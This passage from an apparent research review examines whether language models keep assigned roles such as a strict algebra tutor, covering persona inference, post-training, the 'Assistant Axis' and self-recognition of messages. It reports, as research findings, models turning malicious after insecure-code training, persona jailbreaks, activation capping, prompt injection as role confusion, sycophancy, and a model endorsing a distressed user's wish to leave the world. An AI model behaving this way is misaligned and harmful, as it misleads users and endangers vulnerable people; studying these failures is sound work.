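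Kang and colleagues also labelled each turn in the MultiWOZ conversations by its function, such as requesting or thanking, and compared sequences of three turns with those in the human conversations. The tandem diverged least from the human sequences, at 0.280, compared with 0.330 for the Mistral base model and 0.346 for the post-trained one. For Qwen2.5-14B, the order of the base and post-trained models was again reversed, but narrowly (0.325 for the base model and 0.321 for the post-trained one). The tandem's replies were also less varied, with eight replies to a Reddit thread amounting to about 5.4 distinct ones, compared with 6.2 for the base model alone.

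These results support the mixture account, but they are weaker evidence that a model infers a particular speaker than they first appear. MAUVE doesn't measure whether a reply fits its conversation, so shuffling a model's replies among the threads would leave the score unchanged. Perplexity does depend on the conversation, but a model can lower it by matching the informal style of human users in general. Each test also supplied the true transcript and required only one turn, so the results don't show that a base model could play the pupil or the tutor through forty turns it generated itself.

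### How a correct inference can lose the role

Suppose a predictor starts a lesson with odds of 9 to 1 that the speaker is a strict tutor rather than an easygoing friend. The speaker's next four turns are chatty, and each is twice as likely to come from the friend. The odds become

$$9\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4=0.5625$$

or about 0.56 to 1. The probability of "tutor" has gone from 90% to 82%, 69%, 53% and finally 36%. With the earlier figures for how often each speaker gives away the answer, the chance that the next reply does so rises from 12.5% to 53%.

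If the starting odds and the likelihoods are right, the predictor has made no mistake, because 64% of recorded conversations that go this way do involve the friend. But a tutor who has joked with a pupil for four turns is still the tutor, and the school's instruction to withhold the answer still applies. Inferring a role is different from being bound by it, because for the predictor a role is only a hypothesis about who is speaking, and enough contrary evidence can overturn any hypothesis with a probability below one.

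Greater confidence at the start only delays the loss. Ten such turns reduce odds of 999 to 1 to just below even. When the model generates the conversation itself, its own words also become evidence. Andreas points out that a model starts with no commitment to any set of beliefs, and that each token it samples adds information about the speaker. One chatty reply, perhaps sampled by chance, makes the friend a more probable speaker of the next reply.

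If a short description fits many people, two runs of a model may give the character conflicting traits. Kang and colleagues don't count this as an error. Their remedy is to add more about the person to the context, such as a long life story.

Experiments on personas show something close to this arithmetic. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave models up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant's answers fitted a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They then measured the probability that the next answer would fit it too. Leaving out a term for direct changes to the activations, their formula for the log odds of the persona after $N$ examples is

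$$\log o = b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ is the starting log odds, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ makes each further example count for less. The full formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out results. If $\alpha$ were 0.5 in the tutoring example, the four chatty turns would count as two. The probability of "tutor" would be 69%, and it would not fall below half until the eleventh turn.

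A formula with fitted parameters can describe a model's behaviour without describing how the model computes it. Still, evidence for another character influenced these models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, even though post-training had given them an assistant character.

The tutoring example considers only a strict tutor and an easygoing friend. A better predictor would also consider a tutor who jokes but never gives away the answer. Four chatty turns would be as much evidence for that tutor as for the friend, so the model could stay in the tutor's role. A model can learn to expect such tutors only if its training text contains them.

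### Whether the training text shows people keeping to their duties

To learn this, a model would need many long conversations in which someone has a fixed duty and keeps to it despite jokes, pleading and pasted solutions. Kang and colleagues say that most dialogue in training text is short or consists of messages that people wrote at different times. Longer records are rare, except for diaries. They also point out that text records what people say they will do more directly than what they do, and that people don't carry out many of their stated intentions. A model may therefore be trained on many promises without learning which ones the speakers kept.

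Novels and plays probably help models learn stable roles, since their characters can remain recognisable for hundreds of pages. But few of them work under written instructions from a school, and plots often depend on someone neglecting a duty.

The theoretical results don't remove this difficulty. Riechers and colleagues limit their argument to text like the training data, and they find that how well a model adapts to one pattern depends on all the others it trained on. Xie and Liang prove that inference can succeed when prompts differ from pretraining documents, but their proof assumes an artificial setting where the pretraining documents are coherent over long stretches. Andreas suggests labelling some training documents with their authors' beliefs and goals. A few dozen annotations greatly improved systems that learn grammar from raw text, so a small number might help here too.

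### How close a finite model comes to the ideal

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, measured the gap between a small model and an ideal predictor. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while a hidden variable with eight possible states slightly altered its choice of words. The state changed about every 20 tokens. An ideal observer, which knew the writing model and the rule for the changes, identified the current state 76.2% of the time. A probe of a 110-million-parameter model trained only on the text was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A model trained on text whose states changed in a different pattern reached 52% on the same documents, so most of the success came from recognising the states in the words, and less from learning how they follow one another.

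The hidden influence supplied roughly 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence per token. The tutor's role in the invented algebra lesson supplied about a tenth as much, an average of 0.006 nats, but it lasted for all 4,000 tokens and so supplied 24 nats in total. The hidden influence supplied only one or two nats before it changed. A fixed role should therefore be easier to identify in the end, if the model can combine weak evidence over a long distance. Scheibner and colleagues' model was slow to learn to do this.

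A model that has identified the speaker must also write as that speaker would. Kang and colleagues report that both base and post-trained models have trouble leaving out knowledge that their character would lack. Base models reproduce many typical human errors and mistaken methods, but usually less often than people do, so a simulated algebra pupil is likely to give more correct answers than a real one would.

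## The case that a stable role comes from training after pretraining

A base model can write lines for a strict tutor or an easygoing friend, and pretraining doesn't commit it to either. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that a developer makes a chatbot by training the model to play one character all the time. According to the third position, the stable role comes from this later training, which selects one of the many characters pretraining supplies and fixes it more or less firmly.

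### Training as evidence about a character

Marks and colleagues call their version of this idea the persona selection model. They argue that a post-trained model still works much like a text predictor, and that post-training changes how it portrays one character, the Assistant, who speaks in the assistant's turns. In this view, each training example is evidence about that character, and Bayes' rule applies to it as it does to a speaker's replies in a conversation. Reinforcing the reply "Try it and see" makes a strict tutor more probable, but also any other character who would say it, such as a tutor who can't be bothered to check. They consider this account too strong if taken literally, because post-training also teaches the model some new things.

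Their main evidence comes from models that learned more than the training examples showed. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests. In unrelated conversations, the model then said it wanted to harm people or take over the world. Someone who slips security holes into code unasked is more likely than most to be malicious, so the examples made a malicious Assistant more probable. When the researchers changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, training on the same code no longer had this broad effect.

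The persona account is easy to fit to a result afterwards. Most people who write insecure code are careless, so it could also have explained a model that had only become careless. The contrast between the two prompts is stronger evidence, because the code stayed the same and only what it implied about its writer changed.

Marks and colleagues also cite a study of GPT-4o's internal activity after training of this kind. One feature, a pattern of activity linked to a concept, controlled the malicious behaviour most strongly. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents, which suggests that the training drew on characters the model had already learned.

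In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. A model can therefore learn to behave like a character from a description. But answering in German is a simple habit, and the experiment did not test whether the model would keep it up when a user pleaded with it to stop.

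### How much of the Assistant the examples settle

At first, there was very little Assistant character for training to select. Marks and colleagues recount that Askell and colleagues made an early version in 2021 by giving a base model fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant behaved helpfully. In *the void* (2025), nostalgebraist argues that this left the character badly underspecified, because the pretraining text contained no such assistant to imitate. Later models filled the gap partly with what people had written about earlier ones. *Signifier flotation devices* (2025), which takes up this argument, counts the chatbot Grok among that first assistant's descendants.

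The gap is probably wider for the algebra tutor's duties than for its manner. A few short conversations can establish a polite, helpful tone, but they can't show whether the speaker must still keep at turn thirty a promise made at turn six.

In the discussion of *the void*, the commenter evhub objects that post-training far outweighs whatever the pretraining text suggests about AI. According to evhub, more writing about misbehaving AI might shift the odds between a good and a bad character by a couple of bits, while post-training applies pressure that is orders of magnitude greater. Suppose pretraining favours an indulgent tutor over a strict one by 4 to 1, which is two bits, and each of 1,000 post-training examples favours the strict tutor by a tenth of a bit. Together, the examples favour the strict tutor by 100 bits, far more than the two bits from pretraining.

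Another participant replies that many characters would behave acceptably throughout training. Under Bayes' rule, training doesn't change the odds between two characters who give every training reply the same probability. If every training lesson ends after six turns, the lessons can't distinguish a tutor who would hold out for forty turns from one who would give in at turn twenty. The 4 to 1 odds from pretraining then stay the same, however many lessons there are.

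The objection and the reply can both be true. Post-training can determine the traits that its examples test, while other traits depend on pretraining and on how the network happens to generalise. Reinforcement learning that rewards consistency over long conversations would widen the range of traits that the examples test.

### Finding the Assistant among 275 roles

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant persona in three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester, ghost and hive. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all.

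They then averaged the model's activations at a middle layer over all the tokens in a role's answers. This gave one vector for each role, or two if the model had often played the role fully and also often played it only partly. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, showed that 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among roles, depending on the model.

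The first direction was much the same in all three models, and the roles' positions along it had correlations above 0.92. Fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. When the models answered as themselves, they were about 3% of the way in from the consultants' end. On the other leading directions, they were nearer the middle.

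To measure this difference directly, Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as

$$v=\bar h_{\text{Assistant}}-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar h_r$$

Here $\bar h_{\text{Assistant}}$ is the average activation when the model answers the questions as itself, $\bar h_r$ is the average for role $r$, and $R$ is the number of roles it played fully. The projection of an activation onto $v$ indicates how Assistant-like the model is at that moment.

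The axis also affects what the models write. When Lu and colleagues shifted the activations away from the Assistant end, models playing a debugger or an economist more often stopped identifying as AI. Qwen, playing the debugger, called itself Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Larger shifts tended to produce mystical or theatrical prose.

Shifting the activations towards the Assistant made the models more resistant to persona-based jailbreaks, which assign the model a character who would give harmful answers. Without the shift, these jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, while the same kinds of question without the assigned character got harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. A single prompt was therefore usually enough to displace the character that post-training had selected in these models.

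### Whether the axis comes from pretraining

If post-training selects an existing character, base models should already contain the axis. Lu and colleagues ran the post-trained Gemma's role-playing answers through its base version and repeated the analysis. The three main directions were close to those in the post-trained model, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83, where 1 means the same direction. The first direction again went from fantastical characters to Assistant-like ones.

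This evidence is weaker than the numbers make it look. It covers one model, and both versions read the same text. A ghost's answers are worded differently from an analyst's, so any good predictor should represent the difference. The result shows that the base model distinguishes these characters when it reads them, but not whether it would keep them equally distinct in its own writing.

A second experiment partly addresses this. Lu and colleagues took the axis from post-trained models and added it to the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, while the models continued openings such as "My job is to". The more they added, the more often the continuations described supportive professions such as therapist or consultant, and the less often they described a religious or spiritual purpose. So the axis was already associated with helpful people in the base models. Lu and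 colleagues infer that the Assistant mainly inherits from these human characters and that post-training later adds other associations, such as being an AI.

### Drift in some conversations but not others

Lu and colleagues tested whether models stay near the Assistant end by having other language models play users in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing help, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, each lasting up to 15 turns. The tested models had no system prompt, so any drift was from the default Assistant rather than from an assigned role.

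In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed within the Assistant's normal range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they moved far towards the other end. All three models showed this pattern, whichever of three other models played the user. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models close to the Assistant role. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model reflect on its own nature, and requests to write in a particular author's voice moved them away from it.

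The meaning of the user's latest message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in the reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. However, people tend to stay on a subject, so the latest message also indicates what the conversation has been about for several turns. Changing only the last message in otherwise identical conversations would separate its influence from that of the earlier turns.

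Lu and colleagues had the models play a role in one turn, then asked a harmful question in the next. Models that were further from the Assistant in the first turn tended to give more harmful answers in the second, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The role itself also mattered, since playing a demon led to more harmful answers than playing an angel, though the two roles were about equally far from the Assistant.

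Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves models towards one region among their possible characters but "only loosely tethers them to it". Their results show that models can both leave that region and return to it. In one conversation, Qwen began as a broker of insider information and gave unethical advice. After the user asked several ordinary how-to questions, Qwen's activations returned to the Assistant's range. Qwen had consistently complied with earlier unethical requests, but it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

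### Holding the activations in range

Lu and colleagues also tried to tighten the tether without retraining. Their method, activation capping, changes an activation $h$ whenever its projection onto the axis falls below a threshold $\tau$:

$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

Suppose that $v$ has length one and $\tau$ is 5. An activation with a projection of 2 is 3 below the threshold, so the rule adds $3v$ and raises the projection to 5. An activation with a projection of 7 doesn't change. Lu and colleagues set the threshold at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-playing data, which was roughly the Assistant's average. They applied the rule to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

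Harmful answers to the persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Since the jailbreaks had succeeded at least 65% of the time before, more than a quarter of the attempts would still work. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and threshold by their results on these same tests, so the figures may somewhat overstate how well the method works.

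They then replayed some of the conversations that had gone wrong. In one, a simulated user in emotional distress became attached to Llama, which eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, Llama recognised the distress and gently suggested contact with other people. The user's messages were the same in both versions, so the replay doesn't show how a person would have responded to the better replies.

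### Why a stable Assistant is not yet a stable tutor

The axis measures a broad difference in character and does not record duties. In Llama, "tutor" was among the five roles most closely aligned with the Assistant end of the first direction. A tutor who withholds the answer and one who politely supplies it might therefore have nearly the same projection, in which case capping would not stop the first from turning into the second.

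The pull towards the Assistant could even make a tutor less likely to keep its role. An algebra lesson consists largely of bounded, technical questions, the kind that kept Lu and colleagues' models near their default. The default Assistant answers such questions, but the school has told the tutor not to. The insider-trading conversation ended well because the assigned role was harmful and the Assistant was safer. If the same pull acted on a tutor, an ordinary request for a worked solution might be enough to make it abandon the school's role for the default one.

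A role far from the Assistant would have the opposite problem. A school might want a model to play a confused pupil so that trainee teachers can practise, and capping could push the model towards sounding like a consultant. Stabilising the Assistant is a separate task from stabilising whatever role an operator assigns, and the evidence that post-training produces stability mostly concerns the Assistant.

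### Selected or created

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains. On one view, the network only runs the characters, as an operating system runs programs, and any goals belong to the characters. On another, the network has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. On a view between these, post-training might build a simple router that chooses which character answers.

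They illustrate the router with a model that developers train to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a character who lies, or it might switch, for those questions only, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. If it switched, neither its usual character nor the substitute would be lying, but the system would still mislead the user. A tutor could likewise withhold answers because the model is playing someone with that duty, or because a router has switched to a character who can't solve the equation. Both would get through an ordinary lesson, but the second couldn't check a pupil's finished solution.

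Some findings suggest that post-training does more than select a character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which a user flips a coin to decide whether to pose a probability problem (heads) or ask for help poisoning a city's water (tails). When the model continued the user's words, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, it consistently favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%. Selecting a character for the assistant's turns would not by itself bias the user's coin flip. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters, though they don't rule out that the network itself has acquired the preferences.

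Post-trained models also have some internal features that their base models lack. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, these made up less than 1% of all features. But such features often relate to refusals and the chat format, so they could matter a good deal for a tutor whose main duty is to decline requests.

Heavier reinforcement learning may make the persona account less accurate. Networks that start from random parameters can learn to play chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, with no human character to draw on. Marks and colleagues therefore expect more post-training to create more opportunities for goals that belong to no character. Their impression, though, is that the account did not get worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. In April 2026, nostalgebraist's *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective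 observations)* gave the impression that assistants' characters were becoming less coherent even as the models became more capable. Lu and colleagues' results can't be used to tell which impression is right, because none of their three models was at the frontier and they had switched off Qwen's reasoning mode.

Post-training selects a role if the base model could already play it in the right context, and creates a role if it depends on something that post-training built. Selection alone cannot produce a character with a prior probability of zero, because under Bayes' rule that probability stays at zero.

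One test would be to give a base model the school's instruction and several long sample lessons in which a tutor keeps following it under pressure. The base model would then write the tutor's side of a new forty-turn lesson, and so would the post-trained version. If the base model kept to the role as long as the post-trained version did, that would be good evidence of selection. A failure would be ambiguous, because a better prompt might have worked.

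A test of the models' internal features could resolve this. Researchers would first find the features that make the post-trained tutor keep refusing late in the lesson. If strengthening the same features in the base model made its tutor keep refusing too, post-training had probably amplified something already there. If those features existed only in the post-trained model, and removing them made the tutor give in without changing its manner, post-training had created the tutor's stability. Lu and colleagues' experiment on base models was a step toward this test, but it measured how characters described themselves rather than how they behaved under pressure.

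Researchers have made a simpler before-and-after comparison for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which would be a serious fault in a tutor. According to participants in the discussion of *the void*, larger base models from Google and Anthropic already scored high on one measure of sycophancy, while OpenAI's did not. A thousand steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback changed the score by less than 5%. Another participant argues that reinforcement learning caused a later episode of extreme sycophancy in an OpenAI model. Later training may therefore mostly create sycophancy in some models and mostly select a tendency that was already present in others.

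That participant also warns about comparing base and post-trained models whose training text runs past about late 2023. Such text can include conversations with earlier chatbots, so an Assistant character found in a recent base model may come from another model's post-training. A clean test would need a base model trained only on text from before chatbots became common.

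## Do models know which words in a conversation are their own?

The algebra tutor's promise, "I'll come back to the sign error", commits the tutor only because the tutor wrote it. If the pupil had written the same words, the tutor would have no commitment to keep. A model can't keep its promises unless it can tell its own messages from everyone else's, however firmly post-training fixes its character.

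A model can identify its own words in a conversation by using the role labels in the chat format or by recognising its own writing from the text alone. The labels matter more for a deployed tutor, because the labelled transcript is usually its only record of what it has said.

### One text under three labels

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested how a message's role label affects a model's activations when the text stays the same. They wrote 150 neutral descriptions of about 50 to 65 tokens, such as an account of the entries on a ledger page, with no "I" or "you" and no instructions. They put each text into an assistant message, a user message and a system message, using each model's own chat template. Any difference in activations therefore came from the label or the formatting that the template adds with it. None of the tested models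 had written the texts, so the experiment concerns the source that the conversation assigns to a text rather than its real author.

To detect a mark of ownership, which they call a self-index, Li and colleagues compared distances between activations:

$$R_A=\frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU}+D_{AS})/2}$$

Here $D_{US}$ is the distance between the user and system versions of a text, and $D_{AU}$ and $D_{AS}$ are the distances from the assistant version to the user and system versions. The role that stands apart from the other two has the lowest ratio. For example, if the user and system versions are 2 units apart and the assistant version is 8 units from both, $R_A$ is 0.25, and the ratios for the user and system roles are both 1.6.

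A layer carries the mark if $R_A$ is the lowest of the three ratios for at least 80% of the 75 texts that Li and colleagues held out for testing. A model has the mark if at least one layer after the first third of its layers carries it. Of 25 open-weight models from 14 developers, 13 had it. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, all 64 layers carried it.

The other twelve models may still represent the labels, because a model that kept the three roles equally far apart would fail this test even if it never confused them. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) reports a direction in the activations of Qwen3.5-9B that separates the user's perspective on a dialogue from the assistant's. Shifting the activations along this direction made the model behave more like a user. Yet Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model from the same series, was among the twelve that failed the test.

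### Having the mark without using it

Li and colleagues then asked each model, "Who wrote the message before this question?", and offered three answers: you, the user or the system. They counted a model as recognising its own messages if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for either of the other kinds. Seven models did, and all seven had the mark. If the mark and recognition were unrelated, the probability of this would be

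$$\binom{13}{7}\Big/\binom{25}{7}\approx 0.004$$

The seven models differ a great deal. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered "you" for 97% of its own messages and for none of the others. LG's EXAONE-4.0.1-32B answered "you" for 17% of its own messages and at most 5% of the others, so it met the criterion even though it failed to identify most of the messages the conversation assigned to it as its own.

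Six models had an internal mark on assistant messages but did not recognise those messages as their own. GLM-4.6V-Flash carried the mark at all 40 layers, but when it answered without reasoning first, it gave "you" a probability of 0.55 for assistant messages and 0.54 for others. Greater general ability doesn't seem to solve this problem, since the results were unrelated to the models' scores on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions and only modestly related to their total size.

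The label also affected the models' predictions when no question followed. Li and colleagues compared each model's next-token probabilities as it read the same words under different labels. In models with neither the mark nor recognition, the assistant label changed these predictions about half as much as a switch between user and system did. In models with the mark alone, it changed them 1.3 times as much, and in models with both, 5.1 times as much (all figures are medians). In Qwen3.8-27B, the assistant label changed the activations as much in the last third of a message as in the first. But the messages were short, so this result shows only that the difference lasts for a few dozen tokens, far fewer than the thousands in a lesson.

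The conversations in this test opened with an assistant message, which is unusual, so Li and colleagues repeated the test on 17 models with a user's request first. Five models recognised their own messages, and again all five had the mark. Google's Gemma 4 31B showed neither the mark nor recognition in the first version, but showed both in the second. Some models may therefore have failed the first version because the kind of conversation was unfamiliar.

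### Moving the mark from one message to another

A correlation between the mark and recognition doesn't prove that models use the mark. To test this, Li and colleagues found, at each layer, the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of a text differed most. They then edited the activations with the rule

$$x\leftarrow x+(yB-xB)B^{\top}$$

where $x$ is the activation to change, $y$ is the activation at the same point when the text carries the other label, and the columns of $B$ are the eight directions. The rule gives $x$ the values of $y$ along those directions and leaves the rest of $x$ alone.

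The experiment covered six models, one of them tested both with and without reasoning. When assistant messages were given the values of user messages, the models answered "you" at most 7% of the time in every case. The reverse edit made every model claim some user messages, with an effect that ranged from 9% of the normal difference between the two kinds of message in GLM-5.3-Flash to slightly more than the whole difference in two smaller models. Edits along eight random directions changed the rate of "you" by at most 15 points. The edited models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two-digit numbers with at least 93% accuracy, so the edits had not simply damaged their reading. These results are strong evidence that the models rely on these directions to answer the question.

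Li and colleagues also devised a guessing game in which the model has to work out which messages are its own, though it is never asked to identify them. The setter chooses a secret number and the guesser tries to find it. One message says, for example, "I'm the setter for this game." If that message has the assistant label, the model is the setter and should reply "Go ahead". If it has the user label, the model should guess a number. The promise about the sign error works the same way, because the label determines who "I" is and therefore who made the promise.

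In eight trial games without edits, four of the six models always played the correct role under at least one wording of the rules. The other two, EXAONE-4.0.1-32B and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B, nearly always acted as the setter, regardless of who had made the announcement. They were also the worst at recognising their own messages. A model like these might treat the pupil's promise as the tutor's.

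Editing the mark changed the parts that the other four models played, though unevenly. Under one wording of the rules, removing it from gpt-oss-120b's announcement turned the model from the setter into the guesser in every completed game. The same edit reduced the share of games in which gpt-oss-20b acted as the setter by 36 or 53 percentage points, depending on the wording. It had no effect on the game in Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, although it had eliminated nearly all of that model's "you" answers. Qwen may have worked out its part from the role label, which the edit left unchanged. Every change was in the direction Li and colleagues had predicted.

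### How much depends on an empty block

Qwen3.8-27B's template puts an empty reasoning block before the text of each earlier assistant message, while user and system messages get nothing similar. Li and colleagues removed the block but kept the word "assistant" in the label. Without reasoning, the model's average probability of answering "you" for its own messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10.

Most of the model's recognition when it answered without reasoning therefore depended on a few tokens with no content. A school that stored its lessons and rebuilt them with slightly different software could remove those tokens without noticing, and the tutor might then treat its earlier replies as someone else's. Recognition held up better when the model reasoned before answering, with a rate of 0.63 without the block. The gpt-oss models also depended less on their added tokens. When Li and colleagues hid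 these tokens from later positions, the rate fell from 0.77 to 0.61 in the smaller model and from 0.97 to 0.94 in the larger. A developer could make a model less likely to lose track of which words are its own by adding the role to the representation of every token.

Li and colleagues deny that template formatting explains the mark, because transferring the mark into a user message, which has no such formatting, is enough to make a model claim the message as its own. But this result doesn't show what normally produces the mark. In Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, the empty block seems to produce most of it.

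Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B have the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B but lack the mark, so architecture alone can't produce it. Li and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the mark forms when developers use reinforcement learning to train a model as an agent, because an agent has to keep its own records apart from tool results and users' messages. The templates of the two earlier models also don't add the empty block, which makes it harder to tell whether the mark comes from training or from format.

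| Model | Layers with the mark, out of 64 | "You" for own messages, no reasoning | "You" for own messages, with reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, block removed | 9 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The layer counts are for the message text when the models didn't reason. Without its block, Qwen3.8-27B is similar to its predecessors in the first two columns but still far ahead in the last, so something other than the current format probably changed between versions. That could be agent training or any other change Alibaba made, including training on conversations that contained the block.

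All seven models that recognised their own messages in the main test had templates that add some formatting to assistant messages. Such formatting isn't sufficient, because GLM-4.6V-Flash also has an empty block and did not recognise its messages. It isn't always necessary either, since Gemma 4 31B succeeded when a user's request came first, although its template adds nothing. Li and colleagues propose comparing one model before and after agent training. Both versions would need to use the same template.

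### Recognising text by its writing

All the models in that study were post-trained. Research on the other ability, recognising one's own writing, includes comparisons with base models. Pretraining provides little training signal for this ability, because under teacher forcing the model's input never includes its own output.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, showed models one text at a time and asked them whether they had written it. The post-trained Llama 3 8B distinguished its own texts from human ones with 52% to 66% accuracy on four datasets, beating chance on three. The base model scored between 48.5% and 50.3%, no better than guessing.

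In a version of the task with two texts side by side, the post-trained model used their length as a clue. Once Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed the texts to equal length, the model lost most or all of its ability to tell its own writing from other chat models' writing. It could still tell its own writing from human writing, so it may mainly have learned what chatbot prose is like.

Another approach is to measure a model's confidence as it reads, without asking it anything. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) used entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it concentrates it on a few. Five post-trained models each read answers that all five had written to the same 20 prompts. Each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The effect was almost absent in models of about 2 billion parameters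 and largest at about 70 billion.

The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no such difference, but it was reading the post-trained version's answers, not its own. G. and Lindsey made a fairer comparison with OLMo 3 32B, whose developer released versions from several stages of training. They tested each version on text it had generated itself. The base model had essentially no advantage on its own text. After supervised fine-tuning, the model had an advantage, but only when the text was in the assistant's turn. Preference training extended the advantage to text outside that turn, and reinforcement learning then widened it. This form of recognition appeared well before any reinforcement learning, which suggests that not all kinds of self-recognition require agent training.

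Low entropy can have a simpler cause than a model recognizing its own text. That text consists mostly of tokens to which the model assigned high probability, and G. and Lindsey found that unsurprising tokens make later predictions more confident even in a base model. When the post-trained Llama used the chat format, its predictions became more confident even after a token that was at least as surprising as expected. Post-training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that the model had already learned in pretraining.

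*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar division in models' awareness of their internal states. Researchers inserted a concept into a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1 identified the concept about 20% of the time, with no false alarms, whereas no base model identified concepts at a higher rate than it gave false alarms.

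### An author or a voice

The post-trained Llama 3.1 70B appears to judge whether it wrote a text more by the text's voice than by who actually wrote it. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports that the model gave a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written its own one-sentence news summaries, and was similarly confident that it had written summaries by its base model. When it had written as a librarian, it later gave a probability of 0.89 that the text was its own, but only 0.05 when it had written as a pirate. If the system prompt made it a pirate again, it usually claimed the pirate's text. A model whose assigned role is far from the Assistant could therefore deny having written its own words after it leaves that role, unless the labels prevent this.

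Models are bad at distinguishing their own writing from that of other chatbots. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave ten leading models texts by all ten and asked which model had written each one. Accuracy was between 10% and 11%, compared with 10% for random guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. Some models associated good writing with those names. These results are compatible with the more positive ones, because a model that recognises a typical assistant's voice can distinguish its own writing from human or pirate-style text but not from other chatbots' writing.

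In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice when text in their own turn came from elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 55% to 68%, where chance is 50%. Models seldom mentioned the inserted text unless asked, and their judgements depended on style and stray formatting. Some were also more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded than if it had failed, which would make them less reliable at taking responsibility for their mistakes.

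### When labels, style and content disagree

In an ordinary lesson, the label and the writing style both indicate the same speaker. When they conflict, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, find that models often judge a text's role more by how it sounds than by its label. Li and colleagues' test could not reveal this because all their texts were equally neutral in style. Their best results show how well models can use labels when style doesn't suggest a different role, as it would if a pupil wrote like a tutor.

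A model's mistake about who wrote something can affect what it does next. *Who Flips?* (2026) tested seven models by showing them arguments against their answers. On average, the models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often when the prompt described an argument as the model's own work from an earlier session than when the same argument was anonymous. A model working as a tutor might likewise give a pupil's faulty reasoning too much weight if it mistook that reasoning for its own.

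Stating the owner's name in the text doesn't always prevent such mistakes. In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) gave two copies of a model different priorities for choosing a delivery service, such as speed for one and reliability for the other, then let one copy read the other's key-value cache, its internal record of the text it had processed. The receiving copy's answers always reflected a surcharge that only its partner's instructions mentioned. But when asked which priority it had received at the start, it named its partner's in about 49% of answers, in both Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the rate expected from a model that ignored ownership.

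The partner's instructions gave the partner's name, and rewriting them in the third person barely helped. But when the partner sent a short written account of its choice as a signed message, neither model ever treated the partner's priority as its own. The shared cache and the signed message differ in more than one way, including the position of the partner's material. In the cache, it occupied the same positions as the receiver's own instructions. Moving it in front of them cut the errors to 5% in Qwen but only to 43% in Llama. Even in Qwen, the receiver then answered correctly less often when Xu asked what the partner's priority was, so the move did not help it tell whose priority was whose.

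## Do assigned roles last through long conversations?

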